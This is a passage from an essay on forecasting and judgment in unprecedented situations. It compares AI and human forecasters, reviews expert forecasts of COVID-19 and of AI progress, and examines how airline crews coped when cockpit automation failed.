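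De Neufville says that top forecasters already use AI to find information. If the Pros at Metaculus do the same, the tournaments are comparing AI with people who have help from AI.

### Scores for events without precedent

Warren Hatch of Good Judgment told the New York Times in 2026 that people will keep an advantage when data is sparse and circumstances are changing, because "machines are backward looking by definition". This is Felin and Sako's claim in a form that tournaments could test. Organizers could rate how far each event departs from precedent before anyone knows the outcome, then compare people and machines at each level. None of the published results described here are broken down this way.

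Some studies come close to sorting questions by novelty. Dominus sorted ForecastBench's market questions by how uncertain the market was, and found that the average forecaster did best relative to the market price when that price was closest to 50 percent. But an uncertain event can be familiar, like a coin toss, and traders can be confident and wrong about a new one. Karkar and Chopra sorted questions by subject. Without news, GPT-5 picked the right answer on 84 percent of geopolitical questions and 52 percent of sports questions, which does not fit well with the view that machines are weakest on geopolitics. However, the geopolitical questions may have been easier, and the study had no human forecasters for comparison.

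Conditional questions, about what will happen if we take a given action, are probably closer to what a decision-maker faces in an unprecedented situation. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, the experts Alexander interviewed still thought the systems were worse than the top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new benchmark and is also using the strategy game *Freeciv*, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real crisis.

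Another obstacle is the small number of questions. In Metaculus's spring season, the bots' average score had a margin of error of about 3.6 points over 99 questions, which implies that scores on single questions varied by about 18 points. If ten of the 99 had concerned something unprecedented, the margin for those ten would have been about 13 points, and only a lead as large as the Pros had in 2025 would have been detectable. Detecting a smaller lead would take several seasons of questions, possibly more, because scores may vary more on novel events than on ordinary ones.

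The choice of questions also limits what any tournament can measure. Paleka and colleagues note that forecasting sites favour topics that competitive forecasters find interesting, and that a benchmark needs questions that resolve within its time frame. Someone also has to imagine an event before anyone can forecast it, and no tournament scores the skill of writing questions. Good Judgment considers people still better than AI at this. In its trials, AI models assumed data that didn't exist, wrote ambiguous rules for settling the answer and missed the political context. The company doesn't say which models it tried, and it sells question writing as a service.

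## Expert forecasts of COVID-19 and of AI progress

Organisers of forecasting tournaments mostly ask about events whose background changes little from year to year. COVID-19 and the recent acceleration in AI are closer to unprecedented, because experts' sense of a normal pace of change became a poor guide. In both cases, researchers recorded experts' numerical forecasts and later compared them with the outcomes.

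### The size of the epidemic

For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public to predict four figures for the end of 2020. They ran the survey that April, about two weeks into Britain's first lockdown. The experts were mostly statisticians, modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists who answered a call on social media. Each person gave a best guess and a range they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the true figure. If people judge their own uncertainty correctly, about 75 percent of such ranges contain the true figure.

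| Figure for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median guess | Public's median guess | Experts' ranges containing the outcome | Public's ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

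The experts did better than the public on every question. They also did better than the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test, whose ranges contained the outcome 10 to 27 percent of the time. But the experts were badly overconfident. On average, their ranges contained 1.8 of the four outcomes instead of three.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts did well on the fatality rates because they knew of preliminary estimates that the public had not seen. If so, the result is weak evidence about who reasons better in a new situation. Nobody could look up the death toll, which depended on how the government and the public would behave over the next nine months, and the experts' median guess was less than half the true figure.

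The survey was informal, and probably few of the experts ran a model before answering. Asking for the best guess first also tends to narrow the range around it, so the method may have exaggerated their overconfidence. However, specialists were also overconfident over a much shorter period. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, pooled the predictions of US disease modellers in 13 surveys between February and May 2020. In mid-March, 18 modellers forecast the number of reported US cases for 22 March, less than a week away. Their pooled 80 percent range ran from 7,061 to 24,180, and the count reached 33,404. A week later it was 139,061, more than the highest figure that 15 of the 18 had considered plausible.

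The modellers did better on the year's death toll. Their pooled range of 195,000 to 1.2 million included the official count of 379,705. Recchia and colleagues point out that scientists in the US administration had announced a high-end estimate of only 240,000.

Experts can't correct for such errors by always expecting the worst, because they overestimated deaths in the previous major scare, the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Only 37 percent of published Ebola forecasts came within 50 percent of the actual number of deaths, and four of the seven best-case forecasts predicted more deaths than occurred. The experts' ranges were too narrow for both COVID-19 and Ebola.

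### A human crowd against epidemic models

Recchia and colleagues compared people with other people, whereas Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) compared people with models in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. Every week from October 2020 to March 2021, research teams submitted forecasts of the coming weeks' cases and deaths to the shared German and Polish Forecast Hub. Bosse and colleagues entered a crowd forecast, which averaged the judgments of volunteers who looked at the recent figures on a website and drew their expectations. They also entered two models of their own. The *renewal model* assumed that each infected person would keep infecting as many others as at present. The *convolution model* predicted deaths from earlier cases, using the usual delay between a positive test and a death.

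The researchers scored all forecasts with the weighted interval score, which penalises wide ranges and outcomes that fall outside them. They divided each score by that of the Hub's combined forecast, the median of the other teams' models. A figure below 1 means that a forecast did better than the combined forecast.

| Forecast two weeks ahead | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Human crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
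| Combined models of the other teams | 1 | 1 |
| Renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Convolution model | – | 1.22 |

The crowd's error was 11 percent smaller than that of the combined models for cases and 26 percent larger for deaths.

Case numbers depend on factors that infection models leave out. On 2 November, Germany announced a partial lockdown, and on 11 November it tightened the criteria for testing. No forecast anticipated the November peak, but the crowd adjusted to the new trend fastest, possibly because its members had read the news. The renewal model continued October's exponential growth and severely overshot. The announcements were broken legs in Meehl's sense, because people could take them into account and the models could not.

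COVID-19 deaths two weeks ahead depend mostly on people who have already tested positive. A forecaster has to multiply recent cases by the share of patients who die and spread the result over the right delay. A model does this calculation precisely, and Bosse and colleagues suspect that people have trouble forming an intuition for it. In support of this explanation, their renewal model, which ignored case numbers when predicting deaths, did much worse than their convolution model, which used them.

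The crowd was also the most overconfident forecaster. Its 90 percent ranges for cases contained the outcome 55 percent of the time two weeks ahead and 38 percent of the time four weeks ahead. The renewal model had larger errors, but its ranges better reflected how large those errors might be.

The official Hub forecast combined human and machine predictions, including those of the crowd and the renewal model. It scored 0.90 on cases, about the same as the crowd alone, and 1.01 on deaths, about the same as the models alone. It therefore matched the better of the two for each outcome without beating it, which falls short of complementarity. Relying on people for cases and on models for deaths would have worked just as well, but nobody could have known this in advance.

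The crowd had only 32 participants, a typical forecast combined predictions from six of them, and the only two who submitted every week were members of the research team. But a later paper, *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, summarises a second COVID-19 study, from the United Kingdom, with a similar result. The crowd was again worse than the models at forecasting deaths, even when the researchers counted only self-declared experts.

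*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* describes an earlier comparison by Farrow and colleagues, in which human forecasters beat the models on two ordinary American flu seasons but did slightly worse on the 2014–15 outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that had been largely unknown in the Americas. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people had a general advantage in new situations. Two flu seasons and one outbreak can't settle the matter, but they fit the view that people's advantage comes from knowing relevant facts and past patterns, which are scarcer when the disease is new.

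These were all fixed models that could not read the news, so the crowd's advantage in forecasting cases is weak evidence of how people would compare with a current language model that can search for news.

### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 forecasting questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the participants did.

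Four of the questions were about future AI capabilities. Three of these were about performance on benchmarks: MATH, which consists of problems from school mathematics competitions; MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level; and QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension on long texts. The fourth was about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

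| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event with a probability of 2.3 percent should happen about one time in 43. One such surprise could be bad luck, but both groups were surprised in the same direction on all four questions. Because all four results reflect the progress of language models, they are closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

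The domain experts clearly did better on AI, but this may not reflect deeper insight. They also expected more progress than the superforecasters did in climate technology, and there their forecasts were further off. In 2024 hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the domain experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Experts who expect a lot from their own field will forecast better when it advances quickly than when it doesn't. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

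Two simple algorithms, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as individual participants. They did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

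The institute had also hoped to learn whose opinions on human extinction and similar risks deserve trust. It found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so short-term accuracy did not show which experts to trust when they disagreed about unprecedented catastrophes.

### A base rate from a slower period

The superforecasters probably misjudged AI because they used the method that usually makes them accurate. They start from the base rate, which works well when things change slowly, as most things do. But their base rate for AI came from years when scores on these tests rose slowly, and it was out of date by the time they used it.

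In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters on Hypermind to predict the best MATH score in mid-2022. They expected 12.7 percent, and the result was 50.3 percent. Most of the increase came when Google's language model Minerva raised the record from 7 to 50 percent. Steinhardt (2023) points out in *AI forecasting two years in* that the superforecasters in the tournament failed to predict Minerva in their first round of answers. They gave only a 5 percent chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55 percent, but the best score had reached 69.6 percent by June 2023. Steinhardt thinks the domain experts may have done better only because they heard about Minerva in time.

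Forecasters also misjudged the shape of the trend. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews his own forecasts, which were higher than most and still too low. He had not fully appreciated that when a test score starts low, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent. A forecaster who sees a score go from 2 to 4 percent and adds the same amount each time expects 6, 8 and 10 percent next. If the score keeps doubling, it will be 8, 16 and 32 percent. The two forecasts are close at first, so early results do little to show which is right. Doubling also has to stop before 100 percent, so a forecaster who assumes it for too long will be wrong too.

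Todd's other mistake was that he often forecast progress halfway between the old rate and the faster one that began in 2024. This was reasonable in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster rate would last, but it continued, so his forecasts were too low.

### Expert panels since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a typical round, reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, and people who work in industry or at policy think tanks.

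Many of the panel's forecasts have already turned out too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 percent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. That score is less impressive than it sounds because, as a reader noted, the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Different models had together already solved three. But under the institute's rules, the panel's forecast for 2026 could no longer be right.

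In spring 2026 the panel forecast a measure by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete 80 percent of the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. The best model's figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

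Todd found the same pattern in revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters, however, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment. Todd is a member of the panel and chose which questions to discuss, so his review is not a complete assessment of the panel's accuracy.

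Mathematics produced the largest surprise. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) was less pessimistic, giving a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd reports that AI solved one of these problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. An early solution doesn't make the 60 percent forecast wrong, but the experts can't have thought one likely within about a year.

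Panel members also forecast how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. When the institute asked when AI would beat its superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. One respondent quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* expected the last stretch to be "brutally hard for AI". The institute published these answers in February 2026 and announced in July that AI had likely reached parity. Parity is not a clear win, and many respondents had argued that a win on this benchmark would prove little. Still, AI systems closed most of the gap much earlier than one would expect from the median forecasts.

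No one seems to have published scores for AI systems on the panel's own questions. The nearest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who asked language models to forecast future scores on AI tests. GPT-5.4 predicted that the best score with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, the test of expert knowledge, would rise from 64.7 percent to 82 percent by October 2027. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, so more than half of the predicted rise had happened with 11 months left. Progress may slow as scores approach the maximum, but so far GPT-5.4's forecast looks about right or too low, and DeepSeek R1, an older model, predicted even smaller gains. A model that learns from human writing about AI may also learn people's outdated sense of how fast AI improves.

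### What Tetlock found about political experts

The panel's chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, did the best-known study of expert forecasting. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, and wondered what "expert" meant if they could all be so sure of such different things. Over about two decades, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005.

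A typical question offered three possible futures, such as an increase, a decrease or no change. Tetlock compared the experts with an imaginary chimpanzee that picks at random, which is equivalent to giving each future a one-third chance. The experts' probabilities matched the actual frequencies less well than these equal probabilities did, but the experts were somewhat better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. They did about as well as educated people forecasting outside their own field, and worse than simple rules that extended past trends. Their accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away.

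Tetlock has objected to the common claim that the study proves experts know no more than a chimpanzee throwing darts, because the average combines two kinds of expert who performed differently. Those he called *hedgehogs* explained everything through one big idea and did no better than chance. The *foxes*, who drew on many ideas, qualified their claims and changed their minds more readily, did slightly better than chance.

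Tetlock also gave undergraduates short briefings and the same questions, and they did much worse than the experts. Recchia and colleagues found a similar gap in 2020. The public's ranges were far too narrow and their guesses were further from the truth, so relying on popular opinion instead of the overconfident experts would have made things worse.

Recchia and colleagues cite Tetlock's finding that experts who advised governments and gave interviews more often were also more overconfident, so the experts people see most may be the least reliable. Confident experts may attract more attention, or seek it. Professional incentives can also make experts less confident. Mandel and Barnes examined more than 3,500 forecasts from real intelligence reports and found that the analysts were, if anything, underconfident. They suggest that analysts are under greater pressure to account for their mistakes.

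### Who adapted

The COVID-19 and AI forecasts show how much a fox's flexibility helps when old patterns fail. After the first year's forecasts for MATH went wrong, Steinhardt began to publish his own. He listed specific ways the models could improve, such as larger networks and better training data, and estimated how much each might add. The June 2023 scores were near the middle of his predicted range for MATH and slightly above the middle for MMLU. He made only these two forecasts for that date, so luck could explain part of his success.

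The crowd on Hypermind had a month longer to think about MMLU and had missed badly on the same test the year before, but its median forecast was only 72.5 percent. Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing systems should give 74.2 percent. For the second year running, the result was far above the range the crowd thought plausible. These forecasters had received clear feedback but had not changed their approach enough.

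Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the forecasts of 421 survey respondents, most of whom followed AI closely, with the outcomes. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. On four other tests, their median was too high once and too low three times, mostly by modest amounts. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and their forecasts were no more accurate than those of respondents who expected this later.

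The same people expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. Many of them had assumed revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year, and it grew nearly fivefold. They had adapted to the new pace of progress on tests, where they had frequent results to learn from, but they had less data on revenue.

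Some forecasters overestimated the pace of AI progress. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes a very rapid takeoff in AI. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's co-authors, found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. Their error was smaller than that of many cautious forecasters, but anyone who planned around their dates would have prepared too early.

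Superforecasters made the least accurate forecasts about AI in 2022, and they have since revised their views more than experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale. Experts who answered both times raised their estimates by 0.20 points on average, and superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39. The median superforecaster also expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. It is too early to say whether the new forecasts are more accurate.

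Forecasters who adapted treated a large miss as evidence that the pace had changed and looked for the cause, while those who didn't adapt treated it as a one-off and went back to the old rate. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition suggest that forecasters need quick, clear feedback to adapt. AI researchers get new test scores every few weeks and epidemic forecasters get new case counts every day, but a political expert may wait years to learn that a theory has failed, and may by then have a way to explain the failure away. Even forecasters who learn quickly adapt only after they have been wrong. The volunteers in Bosse and colleagues' study adjusted to the German epidemic's turn in November sooner than any model, but like the models, they had not predicted it.

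## Pilots when the automation fails

A pilot may have only minutes or seconds to find out that an old pattern has failed, while a forecaster can take weeks. Computers do most of the flying on an ordinary airline flight, and the crew has to cope when the computers can't handle a situation. Three Airbus crews had to do this between October 2008 and June 2009. The crews of US Airways flight 1549 and Qantas flight 72 got their aircraft down without any deaths. The crew of Air France flight 447 crashed an aircraft that was still flyable. Flight recorders let investigators work out, almost second by second, what each crew did and what information it had.

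### Landing on the Hudson

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese less than two minutes after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport. Each engine took in at least two birds weighing about eight pounds each and lost almost all its thrust. About three and a half minutes later, the captain landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived, five of them with serious injuries.

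The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the accident, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), shows how poorly the crew's instructions fitted the situation. Airbus had written its checklist for losing both engines with failures above 20,000 feet in mind, because its aircraft spend most of their time that high. The checklist was three pages long, and the crew got through about a third of it. US Airways trained pilots for this emergency in a simulator, but the exercise began at 25,000 feet and ended once they had restarted an engine, so they never practised landing without one.

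The crew could still use ordinary flying skill. An airliner without thrust glides the same way over a city as anywhere else, and pilots judge on every flight whether they will reach a runway from a given height and speed. The captain told investigators that they were "too far away, too low, and too slow" to reach Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey. The situation was a new combination of known things, one of the four degrees of novelty, and it largely met Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition.

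The captain also helped by starting the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that supplies electricity, before the checklist called for it. Starting the unit was the eleventh step, and the crew never got past the ninth. His decision kept the flight computers in their normal mode, in which they protect the aircraft against a *stall*, the loss of lift when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle.

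The captain may have needed the computers' protection against a stall. He believed he had kept a safe speed, but in the last 200 feet the aircraft flew 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that leaves a proper margin above a stall. The NTSB attributes this to stress and task overload, and a warning about low ground had suppressed the one about low speed. The captain chose to land on the river, an option no system on board was designed to consider, while the computers guarded against a mistake he didn't know he was making. Their abilities seem to have been complementary, though we can't tell from a single flight how either would have done alone.

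### Could the aircraft have reached a runway?

The investigators had pilots fly the emergency in a simulator, starting just before the engines lost thrust. The pilots landed successfully in eight of 15 valid attempts to reach an airport.

| Runway | Attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |

In the successful attempts, the pilots turned towards the airport immediately. A real crew first has to recognise what has happened and decide what to do. When the investigators allowed for this by having a pilot wait 35 seconds before turning back to runway 13, the attempt failed. The NTSB concluded that ditching in the river gave the best chance of a survivable accident.

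One delayed attempt is weak evidence, but the captain had another good reason for his choice. He could not have reversed a decision to turn towards LaGuardia, and the direct route crossed Manhattan. Nearly half the simulated attempts failed even with an immediate turn, and a real failure could have killed people on the ground as well as everyone on board.

The trials also suggest that an automatic system that turned within a second or two would have had a fair chance of reaching runway 13, an option the crew lost while working out what had happened. But the system would have had to establish at once that the thrust was gone for good, and the engines' sensors could detect a problem but not identify the damage. Neither the crew nor the computers could determine that the engines were beyond restarting, and the first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart them. The NTSB recommended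 developing engine controls that could show pilots whether an engine was still usable.

Other simulator runs tested the water landing. The safety standard assumed a descent angle of about half a degree at touchdown. In 11 of 12 valid runs, pilots touched down at 1.5 to 3.6 degrees, and the captain's angle had been 3.4. By this measure, his touchdown was about as good as other pilots managed in a simulator when they knew what was coming, and his best decision was where to land.

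### A stall that nobody recognised

Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 1 June 2009 when its autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The flight computers rejected the inconsistent speeds and switched to a mode without stall protection. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in charge of the Airbus A330. The plane hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

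*Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, describes how the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed, and began to stall within a minute of the disconnection. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but he mostly kept pulling it up. The captain returned to the cockpit after about 90 seconds, but none of the three pilots ever identified the stall.

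When the investigators simulated roughly the first 50 seconds without the co-pilot's inputs, the aircraft rolled slowly to the left, but its height and nose angle changed little. No display showed wrong speeds for more than about a minute. The crew could therefore have flown on safely by keeping the wings level and holding a nose angle and thrust suitable for cruising, which is roughly what the official procedure for unreliable speeds required.

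These pilots had not faced this failure before, but Airbus had a procedure for it and was already having airlines replace the probes. A fixed rule would have done better than the crew's improvisation, as Meehl's formulas did better than most clinicians. The BEA thinks the co-pilot may have believed the aircraft was flying too fast. If so, his nose-up response was a case of what Meehl called seeing a broken leg that isn't there.

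The aircraft's design made the mistake harder to correct. The stall warning depended on sensors that measure the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The computers treated these sensors' readings as invalid whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so in the deep stall the warning stopped when the situation was at its worst. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice he then pulled the nose up, and the warning stopped.

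Guidance bars on his display also kept disappearing and returning, sometimes with an instruction to raise the nose. The cockpit screen listed several consequences of the fault, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but no message showed that the measured speeds disagreed, although the computers had already detected this. Unlike in Meehl's broken-leg case, the machine had the important information, but its designers had not provided a clear way to show it to the crew.

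### Crews that had the same fault

The BEA also studied 13 other cases in which Airbus A330 or A340 aircraft lost reliable speed readings while cruising. All 13 crews kept their aircraft within safe limits, and altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents after stall warnings. In one case the speed readings stayed wrong for three minutes and 20 seconds, far longer than on flight 447.

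These crews got through by changing little until the instruments recovered, not by making a better diagnosis. Four of them failed to identify the problem as unreliable speed, and the records show no sign that any of the 13 carried out the official procedure. In accounts from a wider set of 17 similar events, many crews noticed a stall warning and tended to think it was wrong. Most of the 13 put flying first, keeping the nose at its usual cruising angle or descending a little to gain a safety margin. The superforecasters who kept their forecasts steady after the bank failure did well for a similar reason.

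The comparison shows that the Air France crew's response was unusual even among crews with the same fault, but not how unusual it was. With no losses in 13 cases, the true rate of loss could be as high as one in five, by the usual 95 percent standard. The selection also wasn't random, because the investigators left out a violent episode on a Brazilian A330 for which they had no crew report. Both pilots in that episode pulled the nose up, then pushed it sharply down in response to stall warnings.

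Routine successes are documented far less thoroughly than accidents. The BEA complains that crews often described incidents too imprecisely for anyone to learn from them, and that analysts sometimes recognized an incident's importance only after examining the recorded data. A fair estimate of how well pilots handle malfunctions would have to include the uneventful cases, because famous flights over-represent both disasters and remarkable recoveries.

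### A computer that pushed the nose down

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia in clear weather. One of the three units that supply the Airbus A330's computers with data on speed, height and angle of attack began sending occasional false values. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, and the captain took over. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded repeatedly. About two minutes after the fault began, the aircraft abruptly pitched down by itself.

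The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011) explains the cause. The flight computers compared the angle of attack from all three units. If one of the two units they normally relied on disagreed sharply with the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked very well for a single false value, but if a second arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers could accept it as real. A safeguard of the kind that protected flight 1549 then endangered the aircraft by responding as if its nose were too high.

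The captain pulled back on his control stick at once, but for about two seconds the aircraft did not respond. It dropped 690 feet before he brought it back to its original height. Nearly everyone who wasn't strapped in hit the ceiling, and at least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. Less than three minutes later, while the crew was working through the fault messages, the aircraft pitched down again, less violently, and again did not respond to the captain's stick for about two seconds.

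The crew had no checklist for this fault, and a fault of this type had occurred only once before, on the same aircraft in 2006. But they could still use their skill in comparing instruments. The captain's display fluctuated, while the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady, and nothing else suggested that the aircraft was near a stall. The captain flew by the steady instruments for the rest of the flight, with the autopilot and automatic thrust off, and landed at Learmonth 50 minutes after the first drop.

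The computers also had correct angle readings, since the other two units worked normally throughout. The captain did better mainly because he used sound information more sensibly, and less because he had information the computers lacked. But his judgment could not prevent either drop. Being able to override a machine helps little when the harm takes two seconds and the machine doesn't respond to the override.

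Airbus then changed the software for the whole fleet, and the ATSB is confident that this type of accident won't happen again. The accident was the only known case of its kind in more than 28 million hours of flying by A330s and A340s. A software update can remove a flaw from every aircraft, whereas each crew has to learn a lesson for itself. But developers can fix only the flaws that somebody has found, as with KataGo's rings.

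### Two stall warnings

Stall warnings sounded in both the Qantas and the Air France A330s after their speed readings became unreliable. The Qantas captain correctly disregarded the warnings. The Air France crew never mentioned theirs, which were real, and may not have taken them in amid the other alarms. Neither always trusting the alarm nor always trusting the pilot would have worked on both flights.

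The crews could have told a false warning from a real one by looking for other evidence. The Qantas captain had two steady sets of instruments that contradicted the warning, and he could see in daylight that the aircraft was flying normally. On flight 447, strong shaking, a high nose and a rapid descent supported the warning, but the pilots were flying at night in cloud and had stopped trusting their instruments. An A330 shakes this way only when it is approaching a stall, but a pilot could misread the shaking because some training material also associated it with excessive speed.

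### Practice without surprise

The Air France co-pilots had practised approaching a stall, but at low altitude, knowing what would happen and with their response prepared. The BEA argues that such exercises teach pilots very little about the shock of an unexpected alarm or its effect on how a crew works together.

In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams tested how surprise affected 18 airline pilots' responses to three simulated emergencies that pilots have to practise regularly: a stall, an engine failure on take-off, and wind shear, a sudden change in wind near the ground. The pilots faced each emergency in the familiar form used in training and in a less predictable form, as it might occur in flight. They responded correctly and similarly when they knew what was coming, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly from pilot to pilot when the emergency was unexpected.

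Because the same pilots faced both versions, differences in ability can't explain the gap. The sample was small. Pilots in a simulator always half expect trouble, so surprise may impair them more in a real cockpit. Casner and his colleagues concluded that airline training may produce memorised skills that carry over only modestly to other situations, a criticism usually made of machines. Pilots who have rehearsed an emergency in one form seem to learn the response better than they learn to recognise when it applies.

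The pilots of flight 1549 could more easily recognize what had happened because they knew they had hit birds and could feel the loss of thrust. The first officer had also just finished his A320 training, so he found the right checklist immediately. Flight 447's crew faced a sudden alarm with no visible cause, followed by a rapidly changing list of messages. Different training may help, since simulator research has found that pilots cope better with an unexpected event after unpredictable and varied exercises.

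### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave a more general reason to expect trouble when people take over from machines. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, with examples from aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who then faces the hardest cases without the practice that the easy ones used to provide.

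Several consequences follow from this.

- **Skills fade.** An experienced operator who has only watched the machine for months may control the process as badly as a beginner. She also has to do so when something is already wrong, and so needs more skill than usual.
- **Knowledge fades too.** Inventing a response to an unfamiliar fault requires a good understanding of the process, which people build up by using it and seeing the results.
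- **A newcomer to the situation lacks the background.** Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The captain of flight 447 came back into a cockpit full of alarms and had no such time.
- **Watching is hard.** Even a highly motivated person can't keep close watch on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour.

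Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it until the correction no longer works. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator has no good way to check those decisions as they happen. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may require the most operator training, because operators rarely have to step in. She thought training should teach general strategies, since nobody can rehearse an unknown fault. She found it ironic "to train operators in following instructions" and then rely on them to supply intelligence.

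Flight 447 fits her argument closely. The co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, and the autopilot disconnected there. But the 13 other crews flew similarly automated aircraft and coped, so a lack of practice makes failure more likely but not inevitable. She argues from earlier studies and doesn't measure how often automation makes things worse overall. Automation could weaken pilots' skills and still prevent more accidents than it causes.

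*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) reports that pilots who use automation keep their ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. The mental skills that manual flying needs are more likely to fade, and retaining them may depend on how actively pilots supervise the automation. If so, besides occasional practice with the controls, pilots need practice in keeping track of the flight and working out what has gone wrong, the two tasks the Air France crew failed at.

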